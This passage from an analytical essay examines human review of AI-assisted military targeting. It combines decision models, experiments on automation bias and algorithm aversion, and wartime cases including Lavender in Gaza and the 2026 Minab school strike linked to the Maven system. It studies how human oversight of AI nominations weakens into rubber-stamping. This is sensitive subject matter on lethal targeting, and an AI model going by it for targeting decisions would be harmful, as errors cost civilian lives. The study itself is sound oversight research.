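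A reviewer at an approval step would struggle to reach 3.16 even with the right weights. The screen often shows only that the AI classified something as a target, not how strong its evidence was. Reviewers who can only approve or reject also cannot add a target that the AI missed.

Confidence scores do not fully solve the problem of how to weigh the person's judgment against the AI's. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider a person and an AI who both give calibrated probabilities. They prove that any fixed rule for combining the two probabilities into a yes or no will, in some situations, be less accurate than the worse of the two judges, unless the rule essentially always follows the same judge. Averaging the probabilities can therefore do worse than either judge alone, and so can following whoever is more confident.

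The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that averaging fails in any particular army. It also assumes that nobody knows how the two judges' errors are related. A force could learn whether to trust the reviewer or the software on each kind of target by recording how both judged the same targets and which targets were valid. The proof leaves one exception, for a judge who is completely certain. If such certainty is never wrong, an officer who sees that a "launcher" is a school bus can safely override the AI. This suggests that a reviewer whose AI is much better overall should stop only its obvious mistakes.

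### When both rely on the same data

The square-root formula applies only if the person knows something that the AI does not. Suppose the AI has nine equally useful and independent pieces of evidence, which give it a *d′* of √9, or 3, and the reviewer has one, for a *d′* of 1. If the reviewer's piece is new, there are ten pieces in all and the combined *d′* is √10. If it is one of the AI's nine, the combined *d′* stays at 3 because the reviewer has added no evidence.

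The reviewer can even make things worse by counting the shared piece of evidence twice, which lowers the combined *d′* from 3 to 2.89. This mistake is easy to make. An officer might see a tilted tube in a drone picture, then see that the software has labeled the object a launcher, and take the agreement as confirmation, although the software may have relied on the same tube.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how this double counting affects decisions as AI improves. If the person and the AI share little evidence, the person with the AI's advice does better than either alone until the AI becomes very strong. With moderate overlap, the advice makes the person's decisions worse when the AI is weak and helps only once it is stronger. With heavy overlap, the advice is never worth giving, so the best policy switches directly from the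 person deciding alone to the AI deciding alone. In all three cases, the AI alone eventually decides best, provided that people never get better at using its advice.

The result depends largely on that last condition, because in the same model a person who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse with the AI's advice than without it. The model concerns estimates of a quantity, with errors that follow bell curves and a penalty that grows with the square of the error. An attack on the wrong house is a different kind of error, so the order of the stages may apply to targeting better than the exact points at which they change.

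Shared faulty data does more damage than overlap alone, because it leads both the AI and the reviewer to the same wrong answer. In the earlier example, the AI with 90% precision made 100 invalid nominations. If 80 of them come from an outdated map that still shows a military depot where there is now a market, and the reviewer checks each nomination against the same map, those 80 will look valid. The reviewer will reject only a tenth of them, as with valid targets. That means catching eight of the 80 and 12 of the other 20, for a total of 20 instead of 60. The overall *r* falls to 0.2, and the ratio at which review becomes worthwhile triples from 1.5 to 4.5. The 80 nominations would also look valid to a second reviewer using the same map.

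In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, Elvers and Elrif (1997) gave people and an automatic alarm separate, partly shared or identical information. Joint sensitivity fell as the two relied more on the same information, and the alarm was not always worth having. Elvers and Elrif thought the conditions with more shared information were probably closer to real life.

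In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, economist Alex Moehring suggested, as a remedy, training the AI on information that the person is not already using. Such an AI might score worse on its own but help the team more. At an approval step, it may be simpler to give the reviewer information the AI did not have, such as a new image from a different sensor.

### Setting the software to suit the reviewer

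The settings that make an AI perform best alone may also be wrong for working with a reviewer. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, made this point about alarms in cockpits, factories and power plants. They modeled the alarm and its operator as two noisy detectors whose errors are partly correlated. Designers usually choose the threshold that best balances detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. In the model, a different threshold worked better for the alarm and operator together, and adjusting it to the operator's workload could greatly improve results.

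The approval model gives a simple version of the same result. If a wrong attack costs ten valid ones, an AI that attacks alone should do so only when the odds that a target is valid exceed ten to one, a probability of 91%. If a reviewer will check the nomination afterward, the AI should propose any target whose odds exceed

(1 − *r*)*C* / (*hV*)

which is 4.4 to one, or 82%, with *h* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.6. Software tuned for the best solo performance would hold back targets between 82% and 91% that are worth sending to the reviewer.

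The result depends on the reviewer's ability to tell correct nominations from incorrect ones. With *r* = 0.1, the required odds return to ten to one because the reviewer filters out nothing. The result would also fail if the extra nominations overloaded the reviewer enough to lower *r*, which is why Sorkin and Woods include workload.

A force could also choose which nominations to review. Suppose the AI's 1,000 nominations at 90% precision consist of 800 that are 99% precise and 200 that are 54% precise, and that its confidence scores separate the two groups. Reviewing only the 200 stops 55 wrong attacks and blocks 11 valid ones, whereas reviewing all 1,000 stops 60 and blocks 90. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that a similar policy worked best in an online fact-checking experiment, where the AI decided when it was confident and passed uncertain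 cases to people. But a fact-checking error does far less harm than a wrongful killing. A commander who considered a wrong attack more than 16.5 times as bad as blocking a valid one would still want someone to review the 800.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a method for the simpler choice between a person and a machine. It compares the expected value of each, using their rates of missed failures and false alarms, the benefits of right decisions, the harm from wrong ones, and how common failures are. How common failures are can decide which is better. For example, suppose an officer attacks 80% of real targets and 2% of other objects, while software attacks 95% and 4%. Among 100 targets and 100 other objects, the software makes 15 more valid attacks and two more wrong ones, so it is the better choice if the harm from one wrong attack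 is less than the benefit of 7.5 valid ones. Among 100 targets and 9,900 other objects, it still makes 15 more valid attacks but 198 more wrong ones, and almost nobody would choose it.

The method's results are only as accurate as those inputs. Error rates measured on a test range may not hold in a city, where nobody knows in advance how many of the objects will be targets.

### Measuring the reviewer's share of the decision

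Douer and Meyer ask how much of the outcome the person actually determines. They define the person's causal responsibility as

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Y* is the AI's classification and *Z* is whether the attack happens. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the numerator is the uncertainty about the attack that remains once the classification is known. The person's share is zero if the classification always determines whether the attack happens, and 100% if it has no effect.

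Suppose an AI with 90% precision examines 2,000 objects and nominates 1,000, and the reviewer approves 850 of them, as in the approval model. The uncertainty about whether an object will be approved is 0.984 bits before the AI classifies it and 0.305 bits afterward, so the reviewer's decision accounts for 31% of the uncertainty. At 99% precision, the reviewer approves 895, and the reviewer's share falls to 24%.

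Douer and Meyer work through the example of a weapon that classifies targets and needs a person to authorize or abort each attack. When the AI was more than twice as sensitive as the person, the person's share dropped below 20%, and at more than three times it was close to zero. When the two were equally sensitive, the person's share was between 40% and 80%, and it was higher when both were poor. The person's share also rose when their priorities were very different from the designers'. With an AI three times as sensitive as the person, a more than tenfold difference between the person's threshold and the AI's raised the person's share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. An officer who cares much more about civilians than the software's settings imply would therefore rely on the AI less, even though it is better at telling targets apart.

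They conclude that merely demanding a human in the loop can be misleading, since a person may carry the blame for outcomes they barely influenced. They also find that human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control can give the person the same share in the outcome, because the same information leads to the same decision whether the person must press "approve" or "abort". This finding ignores time, as they acknowledge, so it would not hold for a Patriot crew facing several tracks at once.

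The calculations assume a rational person who knows exactly how good the AI is, has independent evidence, and never tires. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) found that the model's values predicted both how much people contributed in experiments and how responsible they felt. But without the assumption of rationality, a high score is weak evidence of good judgment. A reviewer who rejected 150 of the 1,000 nominations at random would also have a share of 31%.

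A low score can also mislead, because the measure averages over all decisions and ignores the stakes of each. A reviewer who rejects one of the 1,000 nominations has a share of about 0.6%, even if that target was a school full of people. The measure is useful for identifying reviewers who have no real influence, but it can't show whether a reviewer is worth having.

### When a less reliable AI keeps people attentive

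All of these models treat the reviewer's ability as fixed. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) instead lets the person choose how hard to work. In its model, an organization wants the best of several options, and either a person or an AI has the final say. The AI finds the best option with probability *E* and otherwise offers nothing. The person finds an answer with a probability that depends on effort, which they would rather avoid. A more reliable AI reduces what the person gains by working, so they work less.

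Take an officer who has the final say and who is just as happy with the AI's choice as with their own. A choice the officer works out alone is worth 80 to the commander, the AI's choice is worth 100, and finding nothing is worth zero. With the simple effort cost that Athey and colleagues use as an example, the results are:

| Chance that the AI finds the answer | Chance that the officer does | Average value to the commander |
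|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 80 |
| 40% | 60% | 64 |
| 80% | 20% | 80 |
| 90% | 10% | 89 |
| 100% | 0% | 100 |

An AI that finds the answer 40% of the time leaves the commander worse off than having no AI, because the officer makes less effort and the AI's help doesn't make up for it. The AI is worth using only if it finds the answer more than 80% of the time. In part of the range below 80%, a commander who had to use an AI would prefer a less accurate one. Athey and colleagues add that an organization might bias the AI toward choices the person dislikes, so that the person works harder to avoid them.

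Giving the officer the final say can also keep them putting in effort. If the officer values the AI's choice only half as much as their own, and the AI finds an answer 80% of the time, the officer's chance of finding one is 60% with the final say and 20% without it. This is a reason to require approval even if the officer is no more accurate than the AI.

The model gives no reason to choose a less reliable AI if the person's effort depends only slightly on the AI's quality, or if the person's aims differ greatly from the organization's. An army can also monitor how carefully its officers work, which the model does not account for, and an officer who dreads killing the wrong people has a strong reason to pay attention however good the software is.

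Deliberately making the software less accurate would also be dangerous in a weapon. Lowering precision from 99% to 95% would give the reviewer 50 invalid nominations per 1,000 instead of ten. To keep wrong attacks at four, the reviewer would have to pay enough extra attention to catch 92% of errors instead of 60%. In the basic version of Athey and colleagues' model, an AI that fails offers no answer, so an inattentive person only misses an opportunity. But targeting software that fails may nominate a house full of civilians, and an inattentive reviewer may approve it.

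## What experiments show about people checking accurate machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine did not flag. An officer makes an error of commission if he approves an attack on a grain truck because the software labeled it a launcher, and an error of omission if he overlooks a family behind the truck because the software did not flag them. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgment. In the approval model, automation bias lowers *r*, the share of invalid nominations that the reviewer rejects, and algorithm aversion lowers *h*, the share of valid ones that the reviewer approves.

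Relying on a machine is a bias only when people rely on it more than its accuracy justifies. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives an example of justified reliance: US Navy F/A-18 pilots must keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer handles it more safely. An experiment therefore has to account for how accurate the machine is and how well people do without it.

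Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that automation bias and short decision times turn the supervision of weapons into rubber-stamping. Three recent experiments with soldiers and officer cadets found little sign of this, but in two of them the machine was wrong about half the time.

### Soldiers and cadets

In the largest of the three, an Israeli study, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 military personnel. Their abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human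 intelligence officers rather than the system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

This is direct evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer proposes. It is weaker evidence that they review well, because a person who turned down a tenth of the system's nominations at random would also seem averse to it. Closing the gap would not necessarily be an improvement. According to the abstract, explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation, but an explanation would do harm if it made people readier to approve a bad strike. The participants also knew nobody would die, and Shereshevsky urges caution about a single study.

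Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested more directly whether people follow wrong advice. They showed pictures of aircraft to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. They practiced on five pictures with feedback and then judged ten more. After each answer, they usually saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right about half the time.

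The design came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people from that sample who were about the same age and had also attended university. The table covers the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
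|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice, without advice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of rounds in which the AI was wrong | About 8% | About 18% |
| The same, counting only people whose first answer was right (estimate) | About 10% | About 35% |

The estimates in the last row assume that first answers were as accurate as in practice. They come closest to measuring how often the AI misled someone, because a person whose first answer was wrong had no right answer to abandon.

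Cadets were therefore much harder to mislead, but the comparison is not entirely fair to the public. A score of 52% is barely better than guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. They suspect West Point's training in decision-making and AI explains it, but they cannot separate the training's effect from differences in who attends a military academy. The two groups also took the test three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

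The figures on distrust are harder to use because they probably overstate it by a lot. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that people discount good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. But these percentages seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, there should have been about 519 trials with AI advice. The analysis contains 516, so it seems to have excluded almost none of them. When the AI agreed with a cadet's correct answer, the cadet had no reason to switch but was apparently counted as rejecting the advice.

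The cadets also switched answers more often when the experimenters told them the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when told it was still in testing (4.6%), while the public barely distinguished between the two. Trusting a tested adviser more would be sensible in a headquarters, but it did not help in the experiment because the "tested" adviser was right no more often than the other.

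In 2024, Australian researchers tested a task closer to firing a weapon. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed 54 trainee officers 12 clips each, about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers and produced a weapon or a harmless object. The trainees had to decide whether to shoot. A third of the clips carried a correct label of the kind that recognition software produces, a third carried a wrong one, and a third had none. The labels made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that the pictures were too clear, so they repeated the test with blurred clips and 27 new trainees.

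The labels again had no significant effect. When the clips were blurred, trainees decided correctly 72% of the time with a wrong label, 69% with a correct label and 67% with no label. But the experiment had so few participants that it could have missed an effect as large as ten percentage points.

The trainees made enough mistakes that good advice could have helped them. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that in one scene with clear pictures, trainees had a 94% chance of deciding correctly when a person in military clothing held a rifle, but only a 32% chance when the same person held an oddly shaped camera. Most trainees would therefore have shot someone holding a camera. Correct labels made no measurable difference to decisions in that scene. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the software after noticing its first mistake, which was reasonable because half of its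 labels were wrong.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. The officers trusted AI more when it was precise, served non-lethal purposes, and left people some control. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. However, the survey measured only what officers said they would trust and did not require them to find any errors.

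### Checking a machine that is seldom wrong

The fear of rubber-stamping is about machines that are nearly always right, since people can easily ignore a machine that is wrong half the time, and are usually wise to. It is much harder to test how people check accurate machines. If the AI in the West Point experiment had been right 99% of the time, all 236 cadets together would have seen only about ten wrong recommendations. Researchers who want to observe how people handle errors therefore tend to include far more errors than a good system would make.

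If a system were 99% precise, 37% of reviewers (0.99¹⁰⁰) would see no wrong nominations among their first 100, and others would fail to notice the errors they did see. These reviewers might never lose trust in the system as the Australian trainees described.

Limited evidence suggests that long runs of correct answers make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues call it a paradox that better software could make this bias more likely.

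In the best-known experiment on the problem, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with the help of AI of differing quality. They had to judge each applicant's mathematical ability, which was not obvious from the résumé. The data came from an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua could compare each judgment with a real score (Collins 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*).

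Recruiters with the better AI did worse than those with the poorer one. According to Big Think, the recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed the AI's recommendations blindly, and did not improve with practice. Those with the poorer AI stayed more alert and got better at working with it. This fits the model by Athey and colleagues, in which people gain less from making an effort when the AI is more reliable.

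Blind copying does not fully explain the result, because recruiters who always copied the better AI would have been exactly as accurate as it was. For the group with the poorer AI to do better, either its recruiters added enough judgment of their own to become more accurate than the better AI, or recruiters with the better AI sometimes overruled it without reading carefully. In the first case, the poorer AI led to better decisions than the better AI could have made alone. In the second, the employer would have done better to let the better AI decide without a recruiter. The answer to the question in Collins's subtitle, whether it is better when the human is asleep at the wheel, would then be yes.

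The experiment is the clearest evidence that better AI can make people check less, but its participants were civilian recruiters judging applicants at a researcher's request. A recruiter who misjudges an applicant's mathematical ability has much less to fear than an officer who approves an attack on the wrong house. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with military reviewers and a highly accurate targeting system.

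### Whether a person and an AI beat the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. They express each result as *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI outperforms about 70% of people without it. But in the comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, with a *g* of −0.35.

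If the law or a commander already requires a person to decide, comparing people using AI with people alone shows whether to give that person AI. To learn how much the requirement lowers performance, a force needs to compare people using AI with the AI alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the analysis included the AI working alone, so there is much less evidence on that question.

The 2026 analysis largely repeats the finding of *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Most of those experiments used traditional AI such as image classifiers, which resemble target recognition software more closely than chatbots do. Human-AI pairs again beat people alone but did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23).

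That average hides two opposite results. When the person was better than the AI, the pair beat both of them (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
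| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

The results suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. With the hotel reviews, people could add almost nothing to the AI's accuracy. By the square-root formula for combining two independent judges, the best possible accuracy for a person and the AI together was about 73.4%. The real pairs scored more than four percentage points lower, and would have been more accurate if they had accepted every answer the AI gave.

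An analyst looking at a sharp picture of a launcher may be like the bird-watchers, especially if the software is mediocre. An officer looking at a score for whether someone belongs to an armed group is closer to the people judging hotel reviews. As recognition software becomes more accurate than analysts, more nominations will resemble the hotel-review case, where a person's approval tends to lower accuracy.

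These averages do not account for how much worse a wrong attack may be than blocking a valid one. Results in both analyses also vary widely between experiments, and the averages mix speed, accuracy and quality. In the 2026 analysis, AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human authors checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage.

### What changes how carefully people check

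Experiments that vary time pressure usually vary something else too. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched their answers about three and a half percentage points more often in harder rounds, but those rounds could have both less time and a more obscured aircraft. In the Australian experiment, some trainees complained that the clips were too slow and that they felt no urgency. They may have ignored the labels partly because they had time to look for themselves.

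When people see the advice probably matters too. In both aircraft experiments, people answered before they saw the advice, and most then kept their answer. At a real approval step, the officer first sees the target already labeled "launcher" and never forms an independent opinion. The aircraft results may therefore understate how often officers would follow a wrong label. A force could copy the experiments by showing the officer an unlabeled picture first, but that would lengthen each review and would not work for targets that only the software can find.

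People who know a little about AI may defer to it more than people who know almost nothing. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, the estimated chance of switching to match the AI's advice was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those in the middle, and 16% among those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make officers more trusting before further training made them more discriminating, but this is a guess, because the survey compared different people and did not train anyone. People who got every practice picture right also switched less often on AI advice, 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

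The evidence on explanations has shifted. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected how well human-AI pairs performed. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that explained its answers, and in the Israeli experiments, people showed less aversion when given explanations. Newer systems may explain themselves better, but experiments with explanations may also differ in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn against treating their comparison as proof of cause.

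They also found better results where people and AI did different parts of a task. In targeting, the software could judge whether the vehicle was a launcher while the officer looked only for civilians nearby, instead of both judging the vehicle. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments with such a planned division, and their average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

None of these experiments varied how accountable people were for their mistakes. The cadets earned a bonus worth 0.1% of their course grade just for finishing. Kahn and colleagues note that psychologists have found people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful failures to act. If that holds for officers, the way the approval step is arranged could affect their decisions. An officer in the loop prevents an attack by doing nothing, so fear of blame would favor rejection. An officer on the loop has to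 act to stop an attack, and may feel safer letting it go ahead.

### From the laboratory to a headquarters

The type of task may matter more than whether the participants were in the military. The recruiters were civilians, but they had to infer a hidden quality from scattered clues, much as an officer does when judging whether a man belongs to an armed group. Their results may therefore be the better guide to how officers would treat membership scores. For vehicles, the better guide may be the results from the cadets, who were future officers and whose task had a visible answer, like identifying a launcher in a clear picture.

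The participants still had less experience than the people who approve strikes. West Point cadets are students, and 51 of the 54 trainees in the first Australian round had never been in combat. Trained image analysts would probably be better at the visual task and so harder to mislead, as were the participants who did well during practice. But analysts would also use the same software for months. The median cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes, which is too little time to get bored or form habits. The recruiters did not improve over just 44 résumés, which suggests that longer experience does not reliably cure inattention.

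Armies have more control over their reviewers than most employers do. Kahn points out that they can set training, test people together with machines, and write procedures for both. But that control can cause errors that an experiment on individuals would not detect. If a headquarters orders its officers to accept every nomination with a score above 90%, an officer who accepts them may be following orders rather than showing bias. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that procedures that require officers to trust the software more than they should could cause such errors even when the officers are well trained, and they propose testing whole teams.

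## What happened when people approved AI-assisted targets in war

Wartime cases lack the controls of an experiment, but the people involved knew the targets were real. Militaries keep most of the evidence secret, so the public record is mostly what officers and officials told reporters anonymously, and governments deny some of it.

| Case | What the system supplied | Time to decide | Where the error entered |
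|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | An aircraft's track, with its altitude | About seven minutes from the plane's takeoff | The crew misreported correct data |
| Patriot, 2003 | A label, "enemy missile" | About a minute in one case | The software's classification |
| Lavender, from 2023 | Names of suspected militants | Reportedly 20 seconds | Reportedly, the inference that a person was a militant |
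| School in Minab, 2026 | Possibly a ranked target and its coordinates | Reportedly a review one to two days ahead | A database entry years out of date |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | A chatbot's reading of cargo data | Not public | The chatbot's answer, which an analyst passed on |

### An airliner in 1988 and two jets in 2003

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Its captain approved the shot while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members mistook it for a fighter and told the captain it was descending toward them. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel. The altitude was easy to check, and another look at the display would have shown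 that the plane was climbing.

The Patriot crews of 2003 had the opposite problem, because they trusted a system that was wrong. In March a battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a British Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. In April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the crew had about a minute to decide, longer than the 15 seconds or less in some American accounts. It also found that the US Army trained crews to react quickly and trust the system. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them a friendly jet. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

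### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli intelligence had used a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to his sources, six anonymous intelligence officers, Lavender scored residents on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Keating, citing the same reporting, writes that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" despite evidence that as many as 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

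The Israeli military denies this, saying that it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. Both sides agree that software helped analysts gather information on suspected militants, but they disagree about whether officers treated its output as a list of people to attack. Israel has not released the records that could settle the dispute. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, notes that Israel has never officially accepted that it killed civilians in strikes on targets that AI helped to find.

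If the officers' account is right, the reviews could have stopped very few errors. Membership of an armed group is among the hardest outputs to assess, and confirming that the target is a man does not establish it. Because this check only screens out women, it misses every case in which the software marked the wrong man. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and 90 of the 100 are men. The check then stops ten wrong attacks and lets 90 through, so *r*, the share of invalid nominations the reviewer rejects, is 10%.

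The error rate is uncertain. According to Abraham's sources, it came from intelligence staff checking a sample of several hundred names by hand, so it leaves out any mistake that both the staff and the software made.

A shortage of people doesn't explain such short reviews. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take about 206 hours, or five weeks of work for one person. At ten minutes each, they would take about 30 people the same five weeks, and an army can spare that many. Ten minutes might still be too short to judge whether a man is a militant, but a reviewer could see who else was in the building.

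Even there, the officers said, a general policy had already settled much of the question, because in the early weeks commanders accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The military replied that it weighs expected civilian harm for each target individually.

### A thousand targets in a day

The joint US-Israeli attack on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. The pace then slowed. According to a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

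The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) is the fullest early account of how the Maven Smart System contributed to the planning. Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The American version ran partly on Claude, Anthropic's language model. Two people familiar with its use told the paper that Maven and Claude together had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. Most of this comes from anonymous sources, but officials and Palantir, which makes Maven, agree that the software mattered. Louis Mosley, a senior Palantir executive, called it "instrumental" to the American war effort, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said on March 11 that AI tools could do in seconds what used to take hours or days. He added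 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

A former senior defense official told The Washington Post that staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. If one commander had personally examined 1,000 targets over 48 hours without sleeping, he or she would have had less than three minutes for each. A commander would normally rely on the staff's work instead, so the quality of the approval depends on what the staff checked.

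The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude, used inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That is close to the number struck, but it doesn't show that people approved every suggestion, because many targets came from lists made before the war and the Pentagon has not published how many nominations its officers rejected.

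By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. In the queueing model, this means the number of worthwhile targets now limited the campaign, rather than the reviewers, who may never have limited it. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

### The school in Minab

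At about 10:45 a.m. on the first day, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children. O'Connor gives a toll of 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182.

Satellite images show that the school building had once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards. Walls separated it from the base by 2015, it had separate entrances by early 2016, and an outdoor play area was visible by 2017. It is fairly clear that the weapon was a Tomahawk missile. ProPublica reports that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, and Iran has no Tomahawks.

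President Trump told reporters on March 7 that Iran had carried out the school strike, but offered no evidence. Within days, unnamed US officials said that a preliminary inquiry pointed to an American strike based on outdated targeting data. In July, Trump said that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible, but doubted that any report could be conclusive. As of September, the military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*.

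The error was years old when the war began. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarizes, an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them, but in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times afterward, but nobody corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old.

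What the reviewers saw is less certain, and two sets of anonymous sources describe it differently. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that people would have reviewed the targets 24 to 48 hours before the attack. Without older images to compare with the current ones, they would have had little reason to doubt that the compound was military. On this account, the reviewers could hardly have assessed the nomination with the evidence they had.

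Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that databases carried warnings about severely out-of-date intelligence on some Iranian targets. According to the article, senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

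Both accounts can be true. From a warning that a record is old, a reviewer can learn that the record can't support an approval, even if the warning doesn't reveal a school. The commander could then have held the target back or asked for a fresh comparison of images. Computer-vision software for that comparison existed, though Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone requested it. If each comparison took an analyst an hour, about 63 analysts working eight-hour shifts could have checked all 1,000 first-day targets in the two days before the attack. Planners had reportedly already spent thousands of hours building the lists.

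Finding 63 qualified people may have been hard. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. US doctrine has a separate, optional procedure for doing so, called target vetting, but it remains unclear whether Central Command used it before the strike.

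Having an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all approve a target also adds little protection if all three rely on the same outdated database entry.

### What Maven had to do with it

Reporters and officials still disagree about whether AI contributed to the school's destruction. The Washington Post reported that Maven identified targets for the operation. But the former defense official who described the approval process warned against blaming the software, and said it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list. American planners had prepared for a war with Iran for decades. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile those lists, and said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones it has already identified.

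These accounts allow at least three possibilities for Maven's role. It may have had no part in this strike. It may have ranked the school's old entry near the top of a list, which would fit Keating's description of outdated data going into the system. Or it may have contributed only by raising the number of targets, so that the staff had less time for each. That could have happened even if no software ever processed the school's entry.

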